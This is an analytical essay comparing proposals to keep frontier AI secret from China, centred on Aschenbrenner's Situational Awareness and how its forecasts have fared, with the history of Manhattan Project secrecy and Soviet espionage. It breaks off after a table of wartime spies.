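# Could government secrecy have preserved a decisive AI lead? A comparison with the atomic bomb

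## What would it mean for secrecy to preserve a decisive AI lead?

The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War, through the Manhattan Project, and for four years afterwards no other country had one. In 2024 several writers and official bodies proposed that the United States keep its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) secret in a similar way. They argued that American companies were ahead of Chinese ones and that this lead could decide the balance of power between the two countries, but that it would be lost if China could steal or copy the work. A prominent example is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI.

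The proposal depends on the claims that secrecy preserved the American monopoly on the atomic bomb and that it could preserve a lead in AI the same way. Testing either claim requires defining "lead", "decisive" and "secrecy", because people use each word to mean several different things.

### When a lead is decisive

A lead is easiest to measure as the time between the leader first having a capability and a rival having it too, but its length depends on what counts as catching up. In the Franck Report, a memorandum sent to the Secretary of War in June 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists guessed that other nations might take three or four years to overcome the American head start, but eight or ten to draw even if America kept working. Language models show a similar spread. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language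 models*, another company had a better model seven months later, but it took twenty-three months for anyone to openly release one as good.

A decisive lead is one long enough for its holder to gain an advantage that rivals cannot undo by catching up later. The idea owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's stricter notion of a "decisive strategic advantage", which Katja Grace (2014) summarizes in *Superintelligence 7* as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom thought a small head start might be enough if AI improved very fast at the critical moment, since a project only slightly behind could still have far weaker AI when the leader reached superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability).

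Grace's summary also includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world because a small group with a good idea still does research more slowly than everybody else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which Christiano found conceivable but unlikely. A large state would need a smaller jump because it starts with a far bigger share of the world's resources, and Christiano allowed that a single country or coalition might keep a technology to itself during a war.

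The size of a lead at any one moment doesn't show whether it is shrinking or reinforcing itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post about a simulated contest between two blocs, counts a lead as decisive only once the gap keeps widening and the follower can no longer restore the balance. Between 40 and 60 percent of the simulations reached a hundredfold gap in income that was still growing. Where AI that speeds up AI research drove the divergence, the median time to that point was about ten years, though some runs took only three. The model leaves out military power and third countries, and its inputs range over wide guesses, so the percentages should not be read as probabilities. The timescales are more useful, because they suggest that a lead of a few months is decisive only if something very fast happens in that time.

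*Situational Awareness* judges a lead by whether it leaves enough time to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, and one to two months would leave none.

### What goes into a bomb and into an AI model

An atomic bomb takes a design and fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at its core. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes producing the material as the first and most difficult stage of the work. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the fissile isotope uranium-235. A country must either separate that fraction from the far more common uranium-238, in complex and expensive plants, or irradiate uranium in a reactor and chemically extract the resulting plutonium. The amounts produced are small. International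 inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity". Specific details of bomb design remain secret, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that the basic principles had been widely known for decades and "cannot be controlled", and that determined research programs could work out the engineering themselves.

Building an AI model takes training data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", which comes from large numbers of specialized chips. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. Examples include the transformer, which is the network design behind modern language models, and better ways of cleaning training data at scale. Insights partly substitute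 for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Ben Cottier, in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, also counts talent as an input, which seems right because much of the know-how exists only in people's heads.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to a user's input. The file is expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Someone who steals the file can therefore use the model without paying to train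 it.

The theft of model weights has no close equivalent in the atomic case. A country that stole a bomb design still needed years to produce the fissile material, whereas a spy who copies a weights file has the finished product and can copy it again. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares such a theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at the Los Alamos laboratory. Stolen insights are more like stolen bomb designs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. But someone who has these can apply the recipe to one generation of models after another.

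### Secrecy and denial

Secrecy keeps information from rivals. Governments maintain it by classifying information, vetting staff, withholding publication, and compartmentalizing work so that each person knows only the part they need. Denial keeps rivals from getting physical inputs such as uranium ore, centrifuge parts, and advanced chips. Governments tend to use secrecy and denial together, so it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other.

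The Franck Report, written by scientists who had worked on the bomb, treated secrecy and denial of materials as separate questions. It argued that the United States could not rely on secrecy for more than a few years, because the fundamental facts were common knowledge and Russian scientists had the experience to retrace the American steps. It also argued against relying on a monopoly on uranium ore, because a country covering a fifth of the earth's land was unlikely to lack large reserves. Either conclusion could have been wrong without the other being wrong. The controls that governments later built around nuclear technology, such as inspections of nuclear material and restrictions on exports of enrichment equipment, are mostly forms of denial.

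For AI, a little notation shows where each policy would bite. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance *p* that a developer gets from an investment of *i* dollars in compute as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Export controls on chips worsen the rival's *f*ₕ, so that the same money buys fewer operations. Secrecy about algorithmic insights holds down the rival's *f*ₐ, so that the same operations yield a weaker model. Theft of weights bypasses the equation, since the thief gets *p* without spending *i*.

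In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner guessed that American chip controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, and complained that American laboratories were leaking insights worth another factor of three. If those guesses were right, poor secrecy would roughly cancel the effect of the controls, and an observer looking only at the size of the American lead might wrongly conclude that the controls were useless.

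### Delay from secrecy

What secrecy adds is a difference between two dates, and nobody ever observes both of them:

**delay from secrecy = the rival's date of success under secrecy − its date of success without secrecy**

"Under secrecy" here means secrecy as people actually practice it, including leaks and spies. Denial has to be the same in both cases being compared, or the difference between them will include the effects of denial as well as those of secrecy.

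A long monopoly does not prove that secrecy worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader tests a bomb in year 0 and keeps the design perfectly secret. A rival starts work the same day and needs five years to build its plants and make the material. It also needs three years to work out the design, but a separate team can do that during construction, so the rival succeeds in year 5. If the leader had published the design in year 0, the rival would still have had to wait until year 5 for its material, so secrecy contributed nothing to the leader's five-year monopoly.

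| Invented case | Physical work | Working out the secret | Success with secrecy | Success without | Delay from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow plants, easy design, side by side | 5 years | 3 years | Year 5 | Year 5 | None |
| Quick plants, hard design, side by side | 2 years | 5 years | Year 5 | Year 2 | 3 years |
| The secret is how to build the plants, so construction must wait | 3 years | 2 years | Year 5 | Year 3 | 2 years |
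| Everything is quick, side by side | 1 year | 2 years | Year 2 | Year 1 | 1 year |

The monopoly lasts equally long in the top three rows, but secrecy's contribution ranges from nothing to three years, depending on whether the secret was what delayed the rival. In the bottom row, the monopoly is short but secrecy accounts for half of it, so a short monopoly doesn't show that secrecy contributed little.

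Real estimates in this form are rare, but one dates from March 1946. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that included Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project. Its covering letter to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) estimated the effect of the United States disclosing the information that other governments needed to discuss international control. The committee thought disclosure might shorten the effort "by as much as a year" for a nation otherwise able to build atomic weapons within five years. For a nation on a much slower schedule, it would make no appreciable difference. The estimate excludes industrial know-how and the construction of the bomb itself, so American secrecy as a whole could have delayed other nations by more than a year.

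Secrets can also lose value without leaking. Two groups may reach the same idea independently, often by building on the same earlier work, and Cottier notes that this "multiple discovery" affects how much difference any decision about sharing makes. Keeping a secret that a rival was about to discover delays the rival very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues speak of an insight's shelf life, which may be a few weeks or several years.

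Falling costs have a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Smaller developers can therefore afford a capability that once took a large budget, even if nobody steals anything. But the same improvements let the leader train a better model for the same money, so a rival may reach last year's frontier without narrowing the lead.

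Secrecy that delays a rival does not necessarily lengthen the lead. If compartmentalization and vetting slow both the rival and the leader by a year, the gap between them stays the same.

### How capability spreads

Diffusion channels are the routes by which a leader's capability reaches others. Hackers or insiders can steal weights. Ideas leak through documents, conversations or a glimpse of a screen. Staff leave and take what they know with them, as the Franck Report expected atomic scientists to do once peace had scattered them across colleges and research institutions. Developers publish papers and sometimes weights, and once the weights are public, RAND observes, there is no value in securing particular copies. Rivals can collect a model's outputs and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. Chips spread through trade, which secrecy can't prevent, so the only help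 is to deny rivals access to them.

### Why the question starts in mid-2024

To ask whether secrecy *could have* preserved a lead, we need a starting date, and the sensible one is mid-2024, when *Situational Awareness* appeared. By then rivals could read about the transformer, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and many tricks for training models efficiently, and secrecy could not have made that knowledge private again. Aschenbrenner conceded that "everything was published" until a couple of years earlier, and that freely available models were pretty good as a result. The open question is therefore how much later a rival who already had those foundations would have reached each further advance if the United States had begun guarding the rest.

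"Could" also limits the question to secrecy that a government and its companies might actually have put in place, which excludes perfect secrecy imposed overnight. Aschenbrenner himself expected that the infrastructure for protecting weights against the most capable states would probably take many years to develop. Advances made in the meantime would have had weaker protection.

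## What did Situational Awareness propose to lock down, and how have its predictions fared?

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues for secrecy based on a forecast of how fast AI would improve. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms added the equivalent of roughly another threefold. He expected further gains from removing obvious handicaps, for example by giving chatbots tools and letting them work through long tasks. If these trends continued, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher, which was his benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

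From then on he expected AI to speed up its own development. Hundreds of millions of copies might do a decade of algorithmic research in a year, so he, like Bostrom, thought a lead of a few months might be decisive. A lead of one to three years might bring as large a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

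American developers could also use part of the lead to improve safety, for example by delaying six months to check that they could control their systems. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepted rules against proliferation.

### Why algorithms came before weights

Aschenbrenner thought China had a clear way to compete, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms." Chinese chips already seemed only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and he expected electricity to limit the largest data centers more than chips would. In ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. That left better algorithms as America's main advantage.

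His estimate of what the algorithms were worth follows from the growth trend. If algorithmic progress multiplies the value of computing power by about 3.2 (the square root of ten) each year, a country *t* years behind needs more computing power to train an equally good model, by a factor of

10^(*t*/2)

A two-year lag means a factor of 10 and a four-year lag means a factor of 100, which is the range he gave. But the result depends on how far behind China would be if it had to find everything for itself, and he assumed it would be years. If China would be only one year behind, keeping the secrets would be worth a factor of about three, no more than his guess for the chip controls.

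Situational Awareness suggested that some secrets might have no substitute. Developers were running out of text to train on. Leading companies were working on ways around the shortage, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and training on computer-generated data. It argued that without those methods, China could not get past the same obstacle however many chips it had.

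This is why he considered algorithmic secrets more urgent than weights. Stealing GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have done little for China without the methods used to train the model, but the methods for AGI were already being developed inside the companies. Weights would become critical once a model could do AI research itself, because even a country that was far behind could steal that model and use it to start its own rapid improvement. Protecting weights would take long preparation, so he wanted that work to begin at once too.

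### The measures and the Project

According to the security chapter of Situational Awareness, in mid-2024 thousands of people had access to the most important secrets at American AI companies, which did almost no background checks. Staff kept sensitive material on easily hacked online services and talked about their work at parties. Even at Google, which probably had the best security, a man accused of stealing AI code only had to paste it into a notes app and export it as PDFs. Aschenbrenner acknowledged relying partly on San Francisco gossip, so his account is better evidence of the general culture than of any one company's defenses.

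He proposed tightening security in stages. The companies could immediately copy secretive trading firms, which manage to protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Perhaps only dozens of people at each company needed the details of a given breakthrough, and the company could vet those people, separate them from other staff and watch them closely. Over the next couple of years, as Chinese espionage grew, he thought the companies would need government help and much harsher measures:

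- data centers with no connection to outside networks and the physical security of a military base, for running models as well as training them
- research staff working only in SCIFs, the secure rooms in which American officials handle secret intelligence
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring, and limits on employees' freedom to leave
- sign-off by several people before anyone runs code
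- hardware encryption and close scrutiny of the hardware supply chain
- regular attempts by the National Security Agency to break in

Companies can't threaten leakers with prison or draw on an intelligence agency's knowledge of how states attack. Situational Awareness cites an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing AGI weights its top priority, it could probably succeed despite an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought that reducing the odds of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

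Aschenbrenner's historical model was the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission results from the Nazis. He replied to those who feared that security would slow research that keeping 90 percent of America's speed was better than keeping none of its advantage. That comparison overstates the case for secrecy because it assumes that China would otherwise steal everything instantly.

Aschenbrenner expected all this to end in "The Project", a government-led program to build AGI. He thought security alone would justify it, but he also wanted a proper chain of command for something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal, and he doubted that competing startups would slow down when safety required it. He did not think the Project had to mean nationalization. The companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers, and work with the Defense Department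 much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He predicted that officials in Washington would grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027, that the Project would be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028, and that superintelligence would exist by 2030.

### Forecasts and advice

Aschenbrenner described his main claim about the Project as "not normative, but descriptive," meaning he thought the government would step in whether or not anyone liked it. He advised starting the Project early and running it competently, locking down the companies, and building the largest data centers in the United States instead of in Gulf dictatorships. He also warned that without a lockdown, China would steal the key ideas and match American capabilities. A company that ignored the advice to lock down therefore met the condition of his warning and did not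 prove him wrong.

People who score the predictions sometimes confuse forecasts with advice. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which covers events up to May 2026, counts the loosening of American chip export controls as a missed forecast. The loosening is better read as the government rejecting Aschenbrenner's advice, since he had praised the controls and called for a more serious effort.

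By December 2026, his forecasts about security, China and the government stood like this:

| Forecast in June 2024 | When he expected it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese spies target American AI companies | Next few years | Borne out |
| Companies leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | Within 12 to 24 months | Open: the deadline has passed, but a theft could still be secret |
| Weights are still vulnerable to states like North Korea when AGI arrives | About 2027 | Open |
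| Freely available models fall far behind private ones | Next couple of years | Failed |
| Stolen algorithms are China's main way of keeping up | Before AGI | Failed, on the public evidence |
| Without a lockdown, China matches American capabilities | By the time of AGI | Open |
| China makes an all-out push for AGI | Next few years | Open |
| A government-led AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Open |

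**Espionage.** Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a *New Yorker* article by Stephen Witt that lists Chinese spying on AI companies among the predictions that have come true. But a company can be spied on without losing anything important. In the comments on *How did Leopold do?*, a March 2026 review of the forecasts, one reader objected that China had not mounted a state cyberattack to steal weights or algorithmic secrets. Another replied that evidence of an attack wouldn't necessarily have surfaced yet. That seems right, since Aschenbrenner's own examples of state hacking include software flaws that take seven years on average to detect.

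The same review found security about as inadequate as he had described. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the analysis from web searches, and Google's Gemini criticized it. The review is weak support for his forecast about weights, because neither model had access to much of the companies' confidential information and both were made by companies under review.

**The gap with China.** Reinforcement learning is the closest thing to a test of Aschenbrenner's argument, because he had named it among the methods that America might still keep to itself. Later in 2024 OpenAI launched o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Dubach describes as comparable and far cheaper to make. He says DeepSeek built it using published research and reverse engineering. If so, Aschenbrenner was right that the ideas would spread but wrong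 about how.

Aschenbrenner had put stolen algorithms first, so Dubach goes too far in describing the failed forecast as one about stolen weights. No one can rule out that spies helped DeepSeek. But if the public account is correct, vetting staff and isolating data centers would have delayed DeepSeek very little, even though the secret was valuable.

Aschenbrenner also expected freely available models to trail by a couple of years, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which its author wrote partly with AI, calls this the clearest miss. The same author, commenting on *How did Leopold do?*, put the open models from DeepSeek and Qwen three to six months behind the frontier. Aschenbrenner had made an exception in case American companies leaked their secrets at once, but the forecast could hold only if leaks explain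 how the open models kept up. Either way, a gap of months means China is still behind, but not by years.

Whether China is making an all-out effort is harder to say. *How did Leopold do?* concluded that competition had intensified much as he predicted. A commenter disagreed, noting that Chinese AI spending looked tiny beside America's and that the government was discouraging imports of Nvidia chips to build up Huawei. China would probably welcome those imports if it thought it was in an existential race.

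**The Project.** As of May 2026, Dubach found no merger of the companies, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies building AGI together. The government had moved closer to the industry in smaller ways. A presidential order of November 2025, the Genesis Mission, put national laboratories to work on AI for science, in language borrowed from the Manhattan Project. Anthropic signed a $200 million defense contract, and its model became the first the government authorized for classified networks. Such contracts fit the Boeing comparison but leave the research in private hands.

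The news since then points the same way. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still demanding a takeover at the end of October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19. A listing doesn't rule out the Project, since Boeing and Lockheed Martin are listed too. The period in which Aschenbrenner expected the Project to begin has only just opened, so it is too early to call the forecast a failure.

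### The objection to his dates

Most of these deadlines depend on AGI arriving around 2027. In August 2024, Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this date rested on several "leaps of faith", including the assumption that language models could reason. The best score on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, was 43 percent, against a human average of 84. GPT-4 solved fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems once the numbers reached five digits. Kannegieter took these results to show that models match patterns without learning the underlying rules.

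The other doubts concerned data and reliability. High-quality public text might run out by about 2028, and nobody knew how to generate artificial data that represented the real world well enough to replace it. Models also made things up, and an automated researcher that built on its own fabrications would soon be useless. Kannegieter preferred the estimate from a survey of AI researchers, which gave a 50 percent chance of automating AI research by 2060. The worry was that a false deadline could lead the government to nationalize laboratories or shut out foreign researchers for no good reason.

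The claim that language models cannot reason has turned out to be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the best score when Aschenbrenner wrote was about 60 percent, and he expected models to solve the test within a generation or two. Dubach reports that a Google model scored 94 percent in May 2026. Experts with doctorates in the relevant subjects score about 80 percent.

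The proof is also an example of how to guard against fabrication, because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects invented ones. Kannegieter's worry applies more where no such check exists. Kannegieter was right that scale alone would not be enough, because training models to reason took new methods. But Aschenbrenner had also expected new methods, so this point does little to distinguish the two forecasts.

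The date of 2060 now looks much too late. In *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a Chinese article about Aschenbrenner's latest letter to investors, 晓静 (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. AI help with research accounted for about 80 percent of that speedup, according to METR. At OpenAI, agents were doing about eight days of work for every human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. AI is already accelerating AI research, although humans are still involved and the 2027 forecast is still unresolved.

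Aschenbrenner has brought his own dates forward. In the letter, dated November 24, 2026, he expected about three years' worth of progress in 2027. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he expected superintelligence the year after. He has a financial interest in these predictions through his hedge fund, which lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. Kannegieter pointed to this interest in 2024, and it is a reason to give METR's estimate more weight than the letter's predictions.

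An earlier date also leaves less time to secure the weights. If superintelligence arrives in 2028 and the protections are not ready, the United States will have to choose, as Situational Awareness described, between pressing ahead with models that China can steal and waiting for the security work at the risk of losing the lead.

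## What did wartime secrecy keep from rivals, and what got out?

Aschenbrenner took as his model Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission results from the Nazis. Szilard began it before any government had a bomb project to protect. In December 1938 scientists in Germany found that neutrons, particles found in atomic nuclei, could split the nucleus of a uranium atom. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, saw that if each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, the reaction would sustain itself and might explode. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructed from the participants' letters and later interviews how Szilard tried to keep this work out of print.

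### The physicists censor themselves

In early 1939 only two groups were running the most important experiment, counting the neutrons. One was around Enrico Fermi and Szilard at Columbia University, and the other was Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. Szilard's circle proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals delay printing them. Authors would share manuscripts only with cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Several American laboratories and two leading British physicists agreed. The French refused because they doubted that everyone would comply, they needed the credit to raise money, and an American news service had given them the false impression that the key result was already public.

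On April 22, 1939, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and some of them alerted the British and German governments, which then began to support research. Weart thinks it may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. This is the clearest case in the history of the bomb of a publication prompting rival programs. But preventing it would have required nearly every research team to stay silent, since Columbia had its own estimate, of about two, ready to print.

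Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans continued. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissile element, later named plutonium. A few weeks later two Berkeley physicists, who had not noticed the connection with fission, published their discovery of the first step in that process.

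The protests that followed, some from Britain, finally led to a working system. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists released the harmless ones and held the rest, and the government had no part in it. American physicists withheld two letters in which Glenn Seaborg and colleagues reported the discovery of plutonium, submitted to *Physical Review* in January and March 1941, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024).

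By then, published research had shown that uranium nuclei release neutrons when they split, and that the rare isotope uranium-235 is the one that matters. Of the discoveries Weart lists as staying unpublished, the important ones are that a reactor could work, that it could use carbon and would make plutonium, and that a country could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

Soviet physicists reached part of the last conclusion anyway. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes an openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, on calculating the amount of material a chain reaction needs. Peierls had wondered whether to publish it. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used it to work out that a bomb would take kilograms of fissile material, not tons. Peierls and a colleague had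 reached the same answer in a secret memorandum that started the British project.

### Badges, bugs and transfers

The Army took over the American work in 1942 and put General Groves in charge that September. The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), records that the Army called the project "Development of Substitute Materials", and that even early internal papers often did not mention plutonium or the bomb. Groves put the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, a remote site in New Mexico, and the plants for making fissile material at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington.

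*Secrets*, Bernstein's review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes how Los Alamos used badge colors to control what its staff could know. Guards with yellow badges could enter the technical areas, but nobody was to tell them anything classified. Clerks with blue badges could know names and schedules. Technicians and secretaries with red badges might know a great deal about their own jobs, but nothing beyond them. Scientists with white badges were in principle told only what they needed to know, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium for all of them. Scientists at Los Alamos could therefore share information fairly freely, though Szilard, who worked in Chicago, complained that compartmentalization slowed the project.

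Security officers tapped telephones and read mail, and they usually removed people they suspected without waiting for proof. In the same museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, gives examples. Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist, lost his place after offering notes to a Communist organizer whose house the FBI had bugged. Martin Kamen, a chemist, lost his after having lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer, although they may have discussed only nuclear medicine.

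These officers were mainly looking for German spies. Haynes says that the FBI and the Army ranked Soviet espionage fourth, after German, Japanese and Italian. No German agent is known to have got into the project, and Haynes counts that as a success. But Groves's precautions never faced a competent German attempt, because German agents in the United States sent their reports through a radio operator who was secretly working for the FBI.

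### Did a missing paper mislead Germany?

The best-known argument that secrecy worked concerns graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. A good moderator absorbs very few neutrons. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce.

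In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the group, took Szilard's side. The following January Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured a much higher absorption. Germany abandoned graphite for heavy water and never got enough of it. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programs, treats Bothe's result as an error, perhaps caused by neutron-absorbing impurities in his graphite. Neutrons diffused about 35 centimeters through it instead of the correct 50 or so. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's value "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

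Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German reports and disagree with the usual story about Bothe. They do not discuss the withheld paper, but their evidence is relevant to it. Physicists express a material's neutron absorption as an effective target area, here in millibarns, and a moderator needs a low figure.

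| Who | When | Absorption by carbon (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg, by theory | 1939 | 3 |
| Fermi and Anderson, by measurement | April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe, by measurement | January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Fermi's measurement, repeated in Chicago | 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern calculation | 2025 | 3.15 |

Fermi's paper would thus have given Germany a number that Werner Heisenberg, its leading theorist, had already predicted. Bothe was testing that prediction when he got 7.5, barely under the 7.8 that another German had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. A published measurement carries more weight than a prediction, so Fermi's figure might have led Bothe to suspect his own graphite. But a German colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected it without Fermi's help, and by April 1941 he had found boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, in the material Bothe had used.

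When the German army reviewed the program in February 1942, it knew about the impurities but still rejected graphite because it believed that making carbon any purer was practically impossible. Park and colleagues think this judgment was reasonable. The best graphite comes from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Coke of every kind was scarce, and the steel industry needed it.

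The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe's test, Fermi ran a similar one on the ash of burned graphite and was just as puzzled by the result. Park and colleagues think Fermi's accurate 1940 figure was almost certainly a lucky mistake. Unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania company saved the American effort, along with a later offer of the highest wartime priority, which got the country's largest graphite manufacturer to cooperate.

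This is convincing about 1942 and a little less so about 1940. If Germany had read Fermi's number in the spring of 1940, it could have begun looking for purer graphite a year sooner. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small amount that year. That would not have been enough for a reactor, and even with a reactor Germany would have been far from a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarizes the historian Mark Walker's conclusion that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists did not believe anyone could build nuclear weapons in time to use them in the war. If Walker is right, secrecy probably delayed Germany very little, if at all.

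The silence may have misled an ally instead. Joliot's colleagues fled to Britain in 1940, still preferring heavy water, and Weart notes that the British then regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

### London, 1941, and the silence in the journals

The Soviet Union learned of the bomb through espionage in Britain, before the Manhattan Project existed. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, reports that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build one. The report behind that decision reached Moscow in October. Holloway names the source as John Cairncross, who, according to Haynes, was private secretary to the minister supervising Britain's atomic work.

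British secrecy had failed, but Moscow did nothing with the report for about a year. The German army was approaching the city, and a weapon that might be ready in two or three years was no help. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, also thought the material might be a trap to make the country waste its resources.

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume. Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because he had helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin, quoted on the bookseller's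 blog JF Ptak Science Books, recalled that the total lack of an American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project was under way.

Breit's committee had let innocuous papers through, but evidently too few to disguise the gap. Flerov could infer that a project existed, but not how to carry one out, and it is hard to tell how much his letter mattered. Stalin signed an order on September 28, 1942, to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible. Holloway connects the order to intelligence, including reports of German work. Kurchatov, the physicist Stalin put in charge, wrote a letter begging Beria for more support, and an archive's introduction to it credits both the spies and the scientists. It seems safest to treat Flerov as one influence among several.

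That autumn Igor Kurchatov read the British report, a year after it had arrived. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

### The spies inside the project

The KGB (the later name of the main Soviet civilian intelligence service, which historians use for convenience) had little success in America until 1944. Nearly every scientist it approached turned it away. The GRU, the military service, did better. The following table combines the accounts of Haynes and Holloway with two later discoveries. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) uses Russian documents and FBI files to trace the case of Clarence Hiskey, and *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times) reports the same historians' work on Oscar Seborer.

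| Spy | Job | Period | What the spy supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarence Hiskey | Chemist at Columbia, then Chicago | By early 1942 to 1944 | Project information; exact contents unclear |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in New York, then Los Alamos | 1944–45 in America | Uranium enrichment research, then the properties of plutonium and a description of the plutonium bomb |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer designing Oak Ridge plants | From early 1944 | Access to plant design; contents not described |
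| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | From October 1944 | Work on the plutonium bomb |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | From late 1944 | What he learned from making components |
| Oscar Seborer | Engineer at Los Alamos | 1944–46 | Bomb design information; details not yet declassified |
| George Koval | Radiation safety technician at Oak Ridge and in Ohio | Until 1946 | Little known |

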